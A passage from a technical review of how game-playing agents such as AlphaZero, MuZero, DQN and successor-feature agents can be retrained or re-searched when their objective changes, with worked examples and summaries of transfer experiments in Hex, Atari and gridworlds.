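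In *Automated Playtesting of Matching Tile Games*, Mugrai, Silva and colleagues (2019) found a difference of this kind in a puzzle game where players swap tiles to make lines of three. They evolved selection formulas for MCTS. Agents that tried to keep many moves available reached their best results early, while agents that tried to score highly improved slowly. Mugrai and colleagues explain that looking one move ahead is often enough to keep moves available, but high scores depend on chains of matches, which are harder to plan.

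They also evolved agents to get the lowest possible score. On three fixed boards, these agents scored between 1,380 and 1,740, compared with 2,340 to 3,840 for random play and 6,460 to 7,080 for the agents evolved to score highly. But they didn't run plain MCTS with the score reversed, so we can't tell how much of the reduction that change alone would have achieved. They ran evolution separately for each objective, with 100 generations, 100 formulas per generation and 50 games per formula, or about 500,000 games per objective.

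*Playtesting* (2021) contrasts MCTS agents that follow a stated utility function with earlier agents that needed training first. MCTS with an evolved selection formula falls between the two, because the formula makes the search faster but is trained for one objective. The alternative to this training is to give the search more time. *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (Bravi, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2018) cites tests by Mark Nelson on more than sixty of the arcade games, in which plain MCTS lost less often when it had longer to plan. Those tests kept the objective fixed, so they don't show how much extra time a new objective would require.

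## Search guided by networks: overcoming a policy and value learned for the old objective

An evolved selection formula adds a little training to a search, but AlphaZero and MuZero depend on training much more because their priors and nearly all their evaluations come from a network trained on the old objective. After the objective changes, either the search has to overcome those priors and evaluations or someone has to retrain the network.

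### Where the old objective is stored

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. At each move it runs a search guided by its current network. Training then moves the network's priors towards the share of visits that the search gave each move, and its value estimate towards the final result of the game. Over many games, the priors of moves that the search rejects fall towards zero. This saves time under the old objective, but may keep the search from finding the best move under a new one.

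*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine which moves are legal, which position each move leads to, and when the game is over. A changed win rule affects the search only when it reaches a finished game, where AlphaZero takes the score from the rules instead of the network's estimate.

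In many games, the end is many moves away from the opening. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. On an 11×11 board a connection needs at least 11 stones, so no game can end before the 21st move. A search from the opening therefore gets nearly all its values from the network. Near the end, the search will reach many finished games and score them correctly, but the position may already be lost by then.

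MuZero uses a learned model with three parts in place of the rules. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. The third predicts the priors and the value from a hidden state.

| What the search needs to know | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Which moves are legal | rules | rules for the current position, learned after that |
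| What each move leads to | rules | learned |
| Which moves to examine first | learned | learned |
| How good an unfinished position is | learned | learned |
| How good a finished game is | rules | learned |

MuZero's search does not treat finished games specially. Its simulations can run past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result. The search has no code for scoring finished games, so an experimenter who wants MuZero to play for a new objective has to train the network further on new rewards.

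Even MuZero's learned model of what each move does may depend on the old objective. Training requires the hidden state to predict priors, values and rewards, but not to match the real position. In the game with 21 stones, where players take up to three at a time, the remainder after dividing the heap by four determines both the winner and the right move. If the model only had to predict those, it could keep the remainder and discard the size of the heap. It would then be useless for an objective that depends on the heap's size, such as winning in as few moves as possible. A real network probably keeps more than the remainder, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

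The learned model is also least reliable for moves the agent would not normally make. In three small environments (the balancing task Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout), MuZero's errors in predicting the value of a sequence of four to eight actions grow as the sequence becomes less likely under the agent's own policy. The prior usually limits the effect of these errors by steering the search towards familiar actions. When the prior gives every action equal probability and random playouts in the learned model replace the value estimates, the search fails completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. A new objective often calls for unfamiliar actions, so giving MuZero more simulations could extend its search further where the model is inaccurate.

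### How long a new best move waits for its first visit

At each position in the tree, AlphaZero's simulations follow the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is its prior, n is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the prior. An untried move starts with Q = 0. In plain Monte Carlo tree search, the bonus for a rarely tried move does not depend on a network's prior.

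Suppose a position has two legal moves, with priors of 0.99 and 0.01, and the change of objective has made the second move better. With c = 1.25, the second move scores 0.0125 × √N while it is untried. The first move scores its average result plus a bonus that shrinks as its visits accumulate.

| Prior of the new best move | Average result of the old favourite | Simulations before the new move's first visit |
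|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | about 1,800 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | about 160,000 |

In the first case only the bonuses matter, and the new move's bonus overtakes the old favourite's once the old favourite has had about 99 visits. In the second case, the new move's bonus, 0.0125√N, must also make up a gap of 0.5. That alone takes about 1,600 simulations, since 0.5/0.0125 is 40 and 40² is 1,600, and overcoming the old favourite's remaining bonus takes roughly 200 more. With a prior ten times smaller, √N has to be about ten times larger, so the search needs almost a hundred times as many simulations.

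These figures assume that the search starts with an empty tree, adds no random noise to the priors and keeps c fixed. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' formula for MuZero, c grows slowly with the number of visits, which reduces the last two figures to about 1,600 and 44,000. The figures also assume that the old favourite's average value stays constant. This is realistic if the values beneath it come from the old network, but if simulations start reaching finished games that now count as losses, the average will fall and the wait will be shorter.

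AlphaZero and MuZero both used 800 simulations per move in board games. Suppose a search of that size has two moves to choose from, and the move favoured under the old objective still scores 0.5. The search then tries the other move only if that move's prior is above roughly 1.5%.

Visiting the new move once also doesn't change the program's decision, because the program usually plays the move with the most visits. If the new move wins the game immediately, the rules score it +1, every later simulation follows it, and it overtakes the old favourite after about 3,600 simulations in total. If it instead leads to an unfinished position that the old network wrongly values at −0.5, its second visit comes only after about 26,000 simulations.

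The simplest remedy for a misleading prior is to give every move the same prior. In the two-move example, this brings the first visit forward to the third simulation. But in a position with a hundred legal moves, the search would divide its simulations among all of them and look less far ahead, and it would still use the old value estimates.

### Searching a maze whose walls have moved

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested this remedy and several others after changing the dynamics but not the objective. They trained agents to get from the top left corner of an 8×8 maze to the bottom right, for a reward of 1 discounted by 5% for each step taken. Two horizontal walls stood in the way, each with a gap on the left or the right. For the test, they moved one or both gaps.

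This is still useful evidence about a changed objective, because there too a correct simulator conflicts with an out-of-date network. But moving a gap leaves many of the network's estimates roughly right, whereas reversing a win rule could make most of them wrong.

Standard AlphaZero did badly when both gaps moved to the opposite side, and its scores did not seem to improve even with a relatively large planning budget (the number of positions it could add to its tree per move). Dropping the prior from the selection formula helped in some of the other mazes but still left the agent far behind the best method. The misleading prior was therefore only part of the problem, and the old value estimates must account for much of the rest.

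Tamassia and Böhmer explain why those estimates persist. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and pays no penalty. If a gap in the wall has closed, the value network still gives a high value to the square in front of it. The simulated agent can then bump into the wall repeatedly, and only the discount lowers the estimate. With a discount of 5% per step, it takes 14 bumps in a row to halve it.

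Their own method, Extra-Deep Planning, makes three changes to the search and none to the network's weights:

- It sets c to 0, so simulations follow the best average result and the prior has no influence on the formula.
- It keeps the relevant part of the tree after each real step, so later searches can build on earlier ones.
- It blocks any action in the tree that returns to a square already visited on the same path.

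The modified agent came close to the best possible route in all the test mazes, even with a small budget. Tamassia and Böhmer then removed the agent's modifications one at a time in the two mazes where both gaps had switched sides. Restoring exploration or discarding the tree lowered performance mainly when the budget was small. Without loop blocking, performance fell to nearly zero at every budget they tried. In a separate test with 512 positions in the tree, the agent without loop blocking still planned towards the closed gap and did not find the way round.

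So a search guided by a network trained for the old objective may need very little extra computation or more than anyone is willing to run, depending on how the search handles the network. The remedy may not carry over to board games, however. Hex players only add stones, so positions never repeat and there are no loops to block. Setting c to 0 could also backfire if the old value network is wrong almost everywhere, because the search would then follow those wrong values with nothing to counteract them.

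### Retraining after the win rule changes

An agent that is being retrained can get past a low prior much sooner than a frozen one. During self-play, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors of the moves available in the current position. Tamassia and Böhmer used 40% noise in training. If that noise happens to be split equally between two moves, a prior of 0.01 on one of them becomes 0.206, and the search first visits that move after about 10 simulations instead of 1,800. If the move does well, the search visits it more, and training raises its prior for the next game.

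Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, come closest to measuring how much retraining an agent needs after a pure change of objective. They trained AlphaZero-like agents for 20 hours each on many board games and variants. They then copied each network into related games, tested it there, and trained it for another 20 hours. In every test, the opponent was an agent trained for 20 hours on the new game only, and both sides searched with 800 simulations per move.

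Most of their variants change the size or shape of the board, but in the six cases below, the board and the legal moves stay the same. Misère Hex reverses the usual objective, so a player who connects their two sides loses. In Broken Line, players try to form a diagonal line of a given length.

| Old objective | New objective | Win rate before retraining | Win rate after 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
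| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex | 0% | 98.3% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex | 0% | 45.3% |
| Broken Line, line of 3 | line of 4 | 5.7% | 46.7% |
| Broken Line, line of 4 | line of 3 | 19.3% | 50.0% |
| Broken Line, line of 5 | line of 6 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Broken Line, line of 6 | line of 5 | 47.2% | 49.8% |

Before retraining, neither Hex agent won any of its 300 games under the reversed rule, although its search scored finished games by the correct rule. This fits the mechanism described above, since 800 simulations rarely get far enough for the new rule to affect play in time. By contrast, lengthening the required line from five to six barely affected the results. But win rates near 50% are hard to interpret, because two agents that draw every game, or that each win whenever they move first, would also score 50% however well they play.

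After retraining on the misère game, the agent that had first learned ordinary Hex won 98.3% of its games against the agent that had learned only the misère game. If the score is the win rate against this reference agent, the reference agent's own score is 50%, so the normalised score S is 98.3/50, or about 2. In the other direction, the retrained agent won 45.3% of its games, so S is about 0.9. With 300 games the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so this result is only weak evidence that learning the misère game first did any harm.

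Even a value of S near 2 is limited evidence for reusing the old agent, because that agent had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20. It shows that 20 hours on the old objective were better than nothing, but not that they were better than 20 more hours on the new one. Soemers and colleagues also tested only at the end of retraining, so the retraining needed could be anything up to 20 hours.

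The starting network matters too. An agent that had learned ordinary Hex on a 9×9 board won 93.7% of its misère games after retraining on the 11×11 board, but one from a 19×19 board won only 3.3%. Games on large boards take longer, so a network completes fewer rounds of training in the same 20 hours, and the 19×19 network may have been a poor starting point. It still lost heavily to a network that had started from random weights, which is clear negative transfer.

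Soemers and colleagues also tried resetting the last layers before the priors and the value, in case the old move preferences were interfering with retraining. They saw few major changes overall. In the ordinary-to-misère case on the 11×11 board, the win rate fell from 98.3% to 93.0%. Most of what helps or hurts a retrained network therefore seems to be in its earlier layers.

McEwan and Thielscher, in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, counted the training itself. They used Generalised AlphaZero, a version that can learn any game written in the formal language of general game playing. Every 50 rounds of training, the agent played 50 games against a plain tree search with two seconds per move. The threshold for each game was the number of wins at which an agent without earlier training levelled off. Three of the cases they report change the winning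 condition:

| New game | Change to the objective | Rounds with transfer | Rounds from scratch | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 Zig Zag | a zigzag of four pieces also wins | 150 | 400 | 63% |
| Connect-5 | five in a row instead of four | 500 | 2,700 | 81% |
| Breakthrough Suicide | winning and losing positions swapped | 150 | 1,500 | 90% |

Each round took between 20 and 80 seconds of self-play. For Breakthrough Suicide, retraining therefore took between 50 minutes and about three hours, compared with 8 to 33 hours for training from scratch.

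Surprisingly, the reversed game shows the largest saving. McEwan and Thielscher suggest that expert networks contain good general information about the game, which would help under either objective. But the reversal of Connect-4 was harder. There, agents did better when they started from a network that had only partly learned the original game and so had less to unlearn. They also did better when the experimenters reset the layer that produces the move probabilities, whereas Soemers and colleagues found that resetting the final layers made little difference.

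The savings are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned the agents' transfer settings but kept the underlying agent's settings constant. The agents were also tested only every 50 rounds, so a count of 150 could mean anything from just over 100 to 150. The savings again leave out the original training.

McEwan and Thielscher had more success with a network that learned from several expert agents, each trained on a different game or variant. It outperformed their other transfer agents in 14 of the 16 variants tested. It had difficulty learning a reversed game when none of the experts had played one, but when the Nim experts included one trained on a reversed variant, there was no discernible negative transfer to other reversed variants. The amount of retraining an agent needs therefore depends partly on how many objectives it was trained on before. Combining the experts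 took only about as long as six rounds of ordinary training, although the experts had to be trained first.

### Networks that predict more than one number

AlphaZero's value network predicts the result of a game as a single number. Some chess and Go programs instead have networks that output separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, or predict the final margin of points. A programmer can adapt the evaluation to certain new objectives by changing the formula that combines these outputs, without retraining the network.

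If a network predicts the chances of a win, draw and loss separately, its predictions can be rescored when the value of a draw changes. For example, a chess network might give White a 30% chance of winning, 60% of drawing and 10% of losing in one position, and 40%, 20% and 40% in another. With a win worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the first position is worth 0.2 and the second 0, so White should prefer the first. If a draw counts as a loss for White, as it does in some tie-break games, the first is worth −0.4 and the second −0.2, so White should prefer the second. A network that had learned only the values 0.2 and 0 could not be rescored this way, because those values don't show how likely a draw is.

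The new formula is still an approximation, because the network learned its percentages from games in which both players were content to draw when they could not win. Once a draw is as bad as a loss, White will take more risks, and the true chances will change. The priors also favour moves that suited the old objective. These errors may be tolerable if the change in the objective is small.

When the objective is reversed, swapping the chances of winning and losing is the same as multiplying the old value by −1, which gave the wrong answer for two of the five heaps in the match game.

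Separate outputs can also fail if the new game has different kinds of result. Soemers and colleagues found severe negative transfer from Diagonal Hex, in which stones connect diagonally, to ordinary Hex. One explanation they offer is that ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the value network had learned to predict results that no longer occur.

### How much search a round of training is worth

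Training and search can partly replace each other, and Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one makes up for the other. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at intervals. He then had some of the 9×9 copies play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training computation, an agent needed about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength, down to a tree of a single position.

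An agent that needs 32 positions per move would therefore need about 480 with only a tenth of the training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits a curve to the results of one of Jones's networks, gives a figure of about 4.1 million arithmetic operations per position, so the extra search would take about 1.8 billion operations per move. If the shorter training run took 10^15 operations, the longer one would take 9 × 10^15 more, and the reduced search would offset this after about 5 million moves.

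Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that compute used for one could replace a similar amount used for the other. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Neumann and Gros later found that playing strength also rises predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), they warn that their results may not apply to AlphaZero in chess, shogi or Go, which are much larger games with different win conditions and mechanics. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving at Go when its search time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, but stopped improving at about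 100 simulations in Atari games. They suggest this is because its learned model is less accurate in Atari games.

All of these experiments tested agents on the objective they had trained for. After the objective changes, training on the old objective and retraining on the new one have to be counted separately, because they can have opposite effects on the search. An agent with more training needs less search, according to Jones's rate. But if more training on the old objective lowers the prior of what is now the best move from 0.01 to 0.001, the search needs about 160,000 simulations to first visit that move, up from about 1,800. Up to a point, an agent that had learned the old game less thoroughly would be easier to redirect by search. McEwan and Thielscher got better results from partly trained networks in reversed Connect-4, which suggests that something similar can happen with retraining.

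Retraining on the new objective should eventually restore a trade-off between training and search like the one Jones found, but the rate of exchange may be quite different at the start. The first few games might correct a handful of very low priors and save a great deal of search, or they might achieve almost nothing if the value network is still wrong in most of the positions the search reaches. Jones's curves of strength against search size are also flat at both ends, so doubling the search could make no visible difference for an agent with a badly outdated network.

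To measure the rate after a change, an experimenter would save copies of an agent throughout its retraining and test each one under the new objective with many different search sizes. Each of the studies above did only part of this. Tamassia and Böhmer varied the search without retraining. Soemers and colleagues, like McEwan and Thielscher, retrained their agents but tested them with a fixed amount of search or thinking time.

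## Model-free agents: retraining a policy whose objective is not used during play

A model-free agent does not search, so the usual way to retarget it is to train it by having it play with the new rewards until its network changes. How long that takes depends partly on how the learning rule spreads the effect of a changed reward from state to state.

### A changed reward in a five-square corridor

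Q-learning is a model-free method that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each move it corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α is the step size. Because each update covers only one move, a change in a distant reward has to spread back through all the states in between.

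An agent might be trained in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with an exit at each end. The right exit gives a reward of 1 and the left exit gives 0. With γ = 0.9, a fully trained agent goes right from every square. If the reward at the left exit then rises to 2, going left becomes the best choice from every square, even square 5, where it is worth 2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.31, compared with 1 for the right exit.

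The old agent will not learn this by playing as before. It leaves on the right each time and receives the 1 it predicted, so the correction is always zero. Suppose the experimenter instead makes it walk repeatedly from square 5 to the left exit. The first walk changes only the estimate for moving left from square 1. The second starts to change the estimate for square 2 if the one for square 1 has risen far enough, and later walks reach the remaining squares in the same way.

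| Square | Old value of moving right | Old value of moving left | New value of moving left | Walks until left looks better, α = 1 | Walks until left looks better, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.62 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 4 | 35 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 5 | 56 |

A step size of 1 is safe here because nothing in the corridor is random. In most games, agents need a much smaller step size to average over random outcomes.

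Deep Q-networks (DQNs) replace the table of estimates with a neural network. They usually keep a replay memory of past moves and train on samples from it, so a single walk can supply all five corrections if the samples are drawn in the right order. But the memory also contains moves recorded with the old rewards.

### What a policy-gradient agent has to relearn

A policy-gradient agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, give a standard form of the rule:

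∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)].

J is the agent's expected score, π(a | s) is the probability that its policy takes action a in state s, and the advantage A is how much better that action is than the policy's average play from the same state. The agent learns to take actions with a positive advantage more often and the others less often.

If the agent estimates the advantage from the results of whole games, one game that ends at the left exit can raise the probability of all the left moves the agent made in that game. But an agent that starts in the middle square and moves left 1% of the time reaches that exit in only about one game in a million.

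A high probability on the old action also slows learning after the agent has tried the new one. Suppose a state has two actions, and the change of objective has made one of them better by an amount d. If the policy gives that action probability p, the average gradient on the network's preference for it is p(1 − p)d. This is 0.25d when p is 50%, but about 0.01d when p is 1%. With small, steady updates, it takes about eight times as long to reach 50% from 1% as from 10%. A low prior in AlphaZero has a similar effect, but overcoming it there takes more search instead of more training.

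When its objective changes, an agent that plays from the screen must still find the ball and predict where it will go. Luo (2026) reports in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that A2C, a policy-gradient method, recovered better from a complete reversal of its preferences between actions than from a change in what it saw. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, A2C ended with a score close to 1 after the sign of the reward was reversed, but reached only 0.326 when the observations were reversed instead.

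### Fine-tuning on altered Atari games

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned agents on different versions of three Atari games. The original cartridges had switches that changed the rules, giving 32 versions of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. The researchers trained Rainbow-IQN, an improved DQN, on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps, then fine-tuned it on the other versions for 10 million. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each version for 10 million and 200 million steps.

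Nearly all the switches change the dynamics or what the agent sees. In Space Invaders, for example, they can speed up the enemy's bombs or make the invaders invisible, and in Freeway they can add traffic. Timed Breakout is the closest to a pure change of objective. The ball and bricks behave as before, but the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible instead of clearing two while losing few balls. It still changes what the agent sees, because the screen shows the time instead of the score.

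| Version | Main change | Old agent, no retraining | Old agent, 10M more steps | Fresh agent, 10M steps | Fresh agent, 200M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed Breakout | objective | 116.9 | 112.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Breakthru (ball passes through bricks) | dynamics | 316.5 | 385.4 | 202.9 | 386.3 |
| Space Invaders, fast bombs | dynamics | 260 | 1,582 | 158 | 1,783 |
| Space Invaders, invisible invaders | observations | 278 | 670 | 350 | 838 |
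| Freeway, thick traffic | dynamics | 0.4 | 23.6 | 5.9 | 25.8 |
| Freeway, thicker traffic, difficulty switch on | dynamics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 27.3 |

In most versions, the fine-tuned agent beat both the unaltered agent and one trained from scratch for the same 10 million steps. With the 200-million-step agent as the reference, the normalised score S after fine-tuning was 0.99 in Breakthru, 0.87 with fast bombs and 0.91 in thick traffic. Fine-tuning took a twentieth of the reference agent's training steps. In thick traffic, the old agent hardly ever got a chicken across the road, yet 10 million steps restored most of its skill, so the score before retraining can be a poor guide to how much retraining an agent needs.

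Timed Breakout gives no useful measure of retraining. Without any retraining, the old agent outscored the fresh agent trained for 200 million steps, which did worse than the fresh agent trained for 10 million. Rusu and colleagues call the low scores on the timed versions their most surprising results. S is 0.11 even though fine-tuning lowered the score, because the reference agent scored lower than the old agent did before fine-tuning. The best explanation is probably that the new objective rewarded much the same play as the old one and that the reference agents were poorly trained.

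Each score averages the best three agents from a search over training settings, so small differences may not mean much. Rusu and colleagues report scores only for the end of training, so 10 million steps is an upper limit on the retraining needed.

A cleaner experiment would change only the reward. *HackAtari*, a 2024 collection of modified Atari games, allows this, for instance by rewarding peaceful play in a shooting game.

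### Moving only the reward

Luo tested a change of this kind in Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. Luo trained agents on an 8×8 grid for 87,000 interactions, then either moved the reward or reversed the controls, and trained them for another 87,000. One agent was a DQN, tested with three versions of its replay memory. The other used Disco103, an automatically discovered learning rule.

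The table gives the number of runs, out of 18, that reached a score of 0.8 after the change, and the average number of interactions needed to reach it. The average counts runs that never reached 0.8 as 87,000 interactions, so it is too low wherever some runs failed.

| Agent | Reward moved: runs | Reward moved: interactions | Controls reversed: runs | Controls reversed: interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
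| DQN, memory of 100,000 moves | 0 | 87,000 | 1 | 87,000 |
| DQN, memory of 28,672 moves | 11 | 73,000 | 18 | 31,200 |
| DQN, memory cleared at the change | 14 | 62,800 | 18 | 9,600 |
| Disco103 | 18 | 44,100 | 18 | 46,300 |

The first three rows use the same DQN network and the same new objective. With the large memory, more than half of the stored moves still carry the old rewards halfway through retraining, and the network keeps learning from them. An experimenter who tested only that version would conclude that the agent could hardly be retrained for the new objective. *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (2018) reports a similar effect in a maze whose rewards and penalties were swapped. Two model-free agents adapted faster with a memory of 100,000 moves than with one of 500,000.

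Clearing the memory is a crude remedy when only the objective has changed, because the old moves are still accurate records of how the game works. An experimenter who knows the new objective could keep those moves and recompute their rewards. None of Luo's versions of the DQN does this.

The DQN with a cleared memory took more than six times as long to adapt to the changed objective as to the reversed controls, while Disco103 took about the same time for both. So a change of objective isn't inherently easier or harder to learn than a change of dynamics. These results come from one small game, and Luo counts the first time an agent reaches the threshold, whether or not it stays there.

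### Why a count of training steps can mislead

Several things, including the replay memory and the amount of exploration, can lengthen retraining for reasons that have little to do with the old objective. Rusu and colleagues began fine-tuning with completely random play, stored 500,000 of those moves, and then reduced the share of random moves to 1%. Luo's DQN was choosing 5% of its moves at random when the reward moved. An agent that explores more will usually find a new reward sooner, so the two counts would not be comparable even in the same game. Random play is not always enough to find the reward. In the hardest Freeway version in the table above, the fine-tuned agent still scored zero, possibly because it never crossed the road and so never received a reward.

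Retraining can also damage skills that the new objective needs. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so correcting its play in one can make it worse in another, which researchers call forgetting. The drop from 116.9 to 112.0 in Timed Breakout may be a mild case, as may a similar drop in the version where the player can steer the ball, but both are small enough to be chance. If an agent forgets a skill and then recovers it, the count includes the time spent relearning it. Keeping old moves in the replay memory helps prevent forgetting, which is another reason to recompute their rewards instead of deleting them.

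The third problem is the loss of plasticity that training can cause. According to *AltNet* (2025), its precise cause is unknown, and researchers often have to infer it from poor performance, so it is hard to tell apart from a deeply learned objective. There are several partial explanations:

- As training goes on, a network's weights tend to grow, so an update of the same size changes its behaviour less. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the network's ability to learn.
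- Some units stop responding to the input. Lee and colleagues connect these dormant neurons to the weak gradients of a policy that has become confident.
- How widely an agent explores matters as well. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the spread of an agent's actions had a significant effect on how much plasticity it lost.

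Lee and colleagues multiply the rewards by a factor that grows slowly during training, for example by 2% every 100,000 steps. The larger rewards keep the gradients from fading without changing which policy is best. They also give recent moves more weight than old ones in the replay memory, which should help after a change of objective. The method improved a DQN's performance by 11.5% on 30 Atari games, but the objective stayed fixed in those tests.

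Resetting part or all of the network is a more drastic remedy. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested resets on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but resets worked better alone than with layer normalisation, another common remedy. They also found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, so an agent can be affected without having trained for long. In retargeting, however, a reset may erase the perception and movement skills that made the old agent worth keeping.

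*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks can keep their plasticity when the task changes gradually, and that blending one task into the next reduces plasticity loss even when the real change is abrupt. However, blending rewards would not help much with a reversed objective, because a mixture of a reward and its negative favours the old policy until the halfway point, where every reward is zero, and then favours the opposite policy.

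To check for these effects, an experimenter can save copies of an agent at several points after its play on the old objective has stopped improving, and retrain each copy. If the later copies take longer, the cause can't be greater skill at the old game. It could still be greater confidence or lost plasticity, and the experimenter would have to retrain the copies with more exploration to tell these apart.

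### Successor features: changing the weights on what an agent predicts

Some model-free agents can respond to a new objective before any retraining, because they learn what will happen separately from how much it is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each move by a list of numbers φ, called features, and write its reward as

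r = φ · w,

where w gives the weight of each feature, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The value of an action under a policy π is then

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w.

The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a and then follows π. They satisfy the same kind of equation as action values, so an agent can learn them by ordinary reinforcement learning, with features in place of rewards. Only w represents the objective, so if the objective changes, multiplying ψ by the new w gives the new value of every action.

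In the corridor, the first feature is 1 when the agent leaves by the left exit, and the second is 1 when it leaves by the right exit. Each is 0 otherwise. The new objective changes w from (0, 1) to (2, 1). For the old policy, which always goes right, ψ is (1, 0) for moving left from square 1 and (0, 0.66) for moving right. The new values are 2 and 0.66, so the agent immediately switches to moving left in that square.

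The agent doesn't switch in square 2, where ψ for moving left is (0, 0.59) because the old policy would turn round and leave on the right. Moving left is still worth 0.59 and moving right 0.73. These values are correct for an agent that follows the old policy after this move, but they don't show what a better policy could achieve. The chess and Go networks that predict wins, draws and losses separately have the same limitation, because their predictions are successor features with three features and no discount.

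Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing ψ for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If the agent had once learned to leave on the left, ψ for moving left from square 5 under that policy would be (0.66, 0). With the new w, moving left would have a value of 1.31, compared with 1 for moving right, and the agent would go left from every square without retraining. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy in every state.

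The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. No choice of w can represent a prize in square 3 of the corridor, for example, because neither feature records a visit there. A designer can add features, but only those the agent learned to predict before the change will help immediately. The dynamics must stay the same too, because ψ summarises what happens under the old ones. Finally, the agent must know w. If nobody supplies it, the agent can estimate it from the rewards it receives, which in the corridor takes one visit to each exit.

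*Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) measured how quickly agents relearned after the reward moved in three gridworlds. Its agent combined successor features with the ability to repeat an action several times. In the hardest gridworld, it relearned about 3.5 times faster than the next fastest agent. Before the reward moved, it had learned at the same rate as a Q-learning agent that could also repeat actions, so its advantage over that agent appeared only after the change.

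Ordinary action values can sometimes be reused as well. *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation* (Vora and Zhang, 2025) considers a new reward that is a known function of old ones. Suppose it is the sum of two rewards that are never negative, and the agent has learned the optimal action values for each. An action with old values of 6 and 1 must be worth at least 6 under the new objective, while one with values of 3 and 2 can be worth at most 5, so the agent can rule out the second action without trying it. Vora and Zhang compute such bounds, tighten them step by step, and remove actions before training starts. They prove that removing these actions never rules out an optimal policy.

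### Agents that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of its goal along with each observation, and trains on many different goals. Changing its goal therefore changes only its input, not its weights. Unlike ψ for a single policy, such a network can learn a different way of playing for each goal. Its performance on an unseen goal depends on how well it generalises from the goals it trained on.

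In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Ellefsen and Torresen (2019) used a network of this kind in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. For each action, the network predicts the player's future ammunition, health and number of kills. Three goal weights between −1 and 1 set how much each counts, and the agent takes the action with the best weighted prediction. The original training used randomly drawn weights for each episode.

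Ellefsen and Torresen froze this network and made the game harder. Monsters had twice as much health, the player started with 10% health and no ammunition, and dying carried a penalty of 100 points. The original weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 made the agent too aggressive, and it often died. They evolved a small second network that set the three weights based on the player's current ammunition, health and kills. The agent scored significantly better, mainly by collecting health and waiting until it had ammunition before attacking.

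In another version, there was no ammunition to find. Without any retraining, the agent played better with fixed weights of 1, 1 and −1, which discourage fighting, than with the original aggressive weights. Evolved weights did better still, even though they often gave a high value to the missing ammunition, perhaps because looking for it kept the agent moving. Even when an agent takes its goal as an input, finding the weights that produce the best play may require a search.

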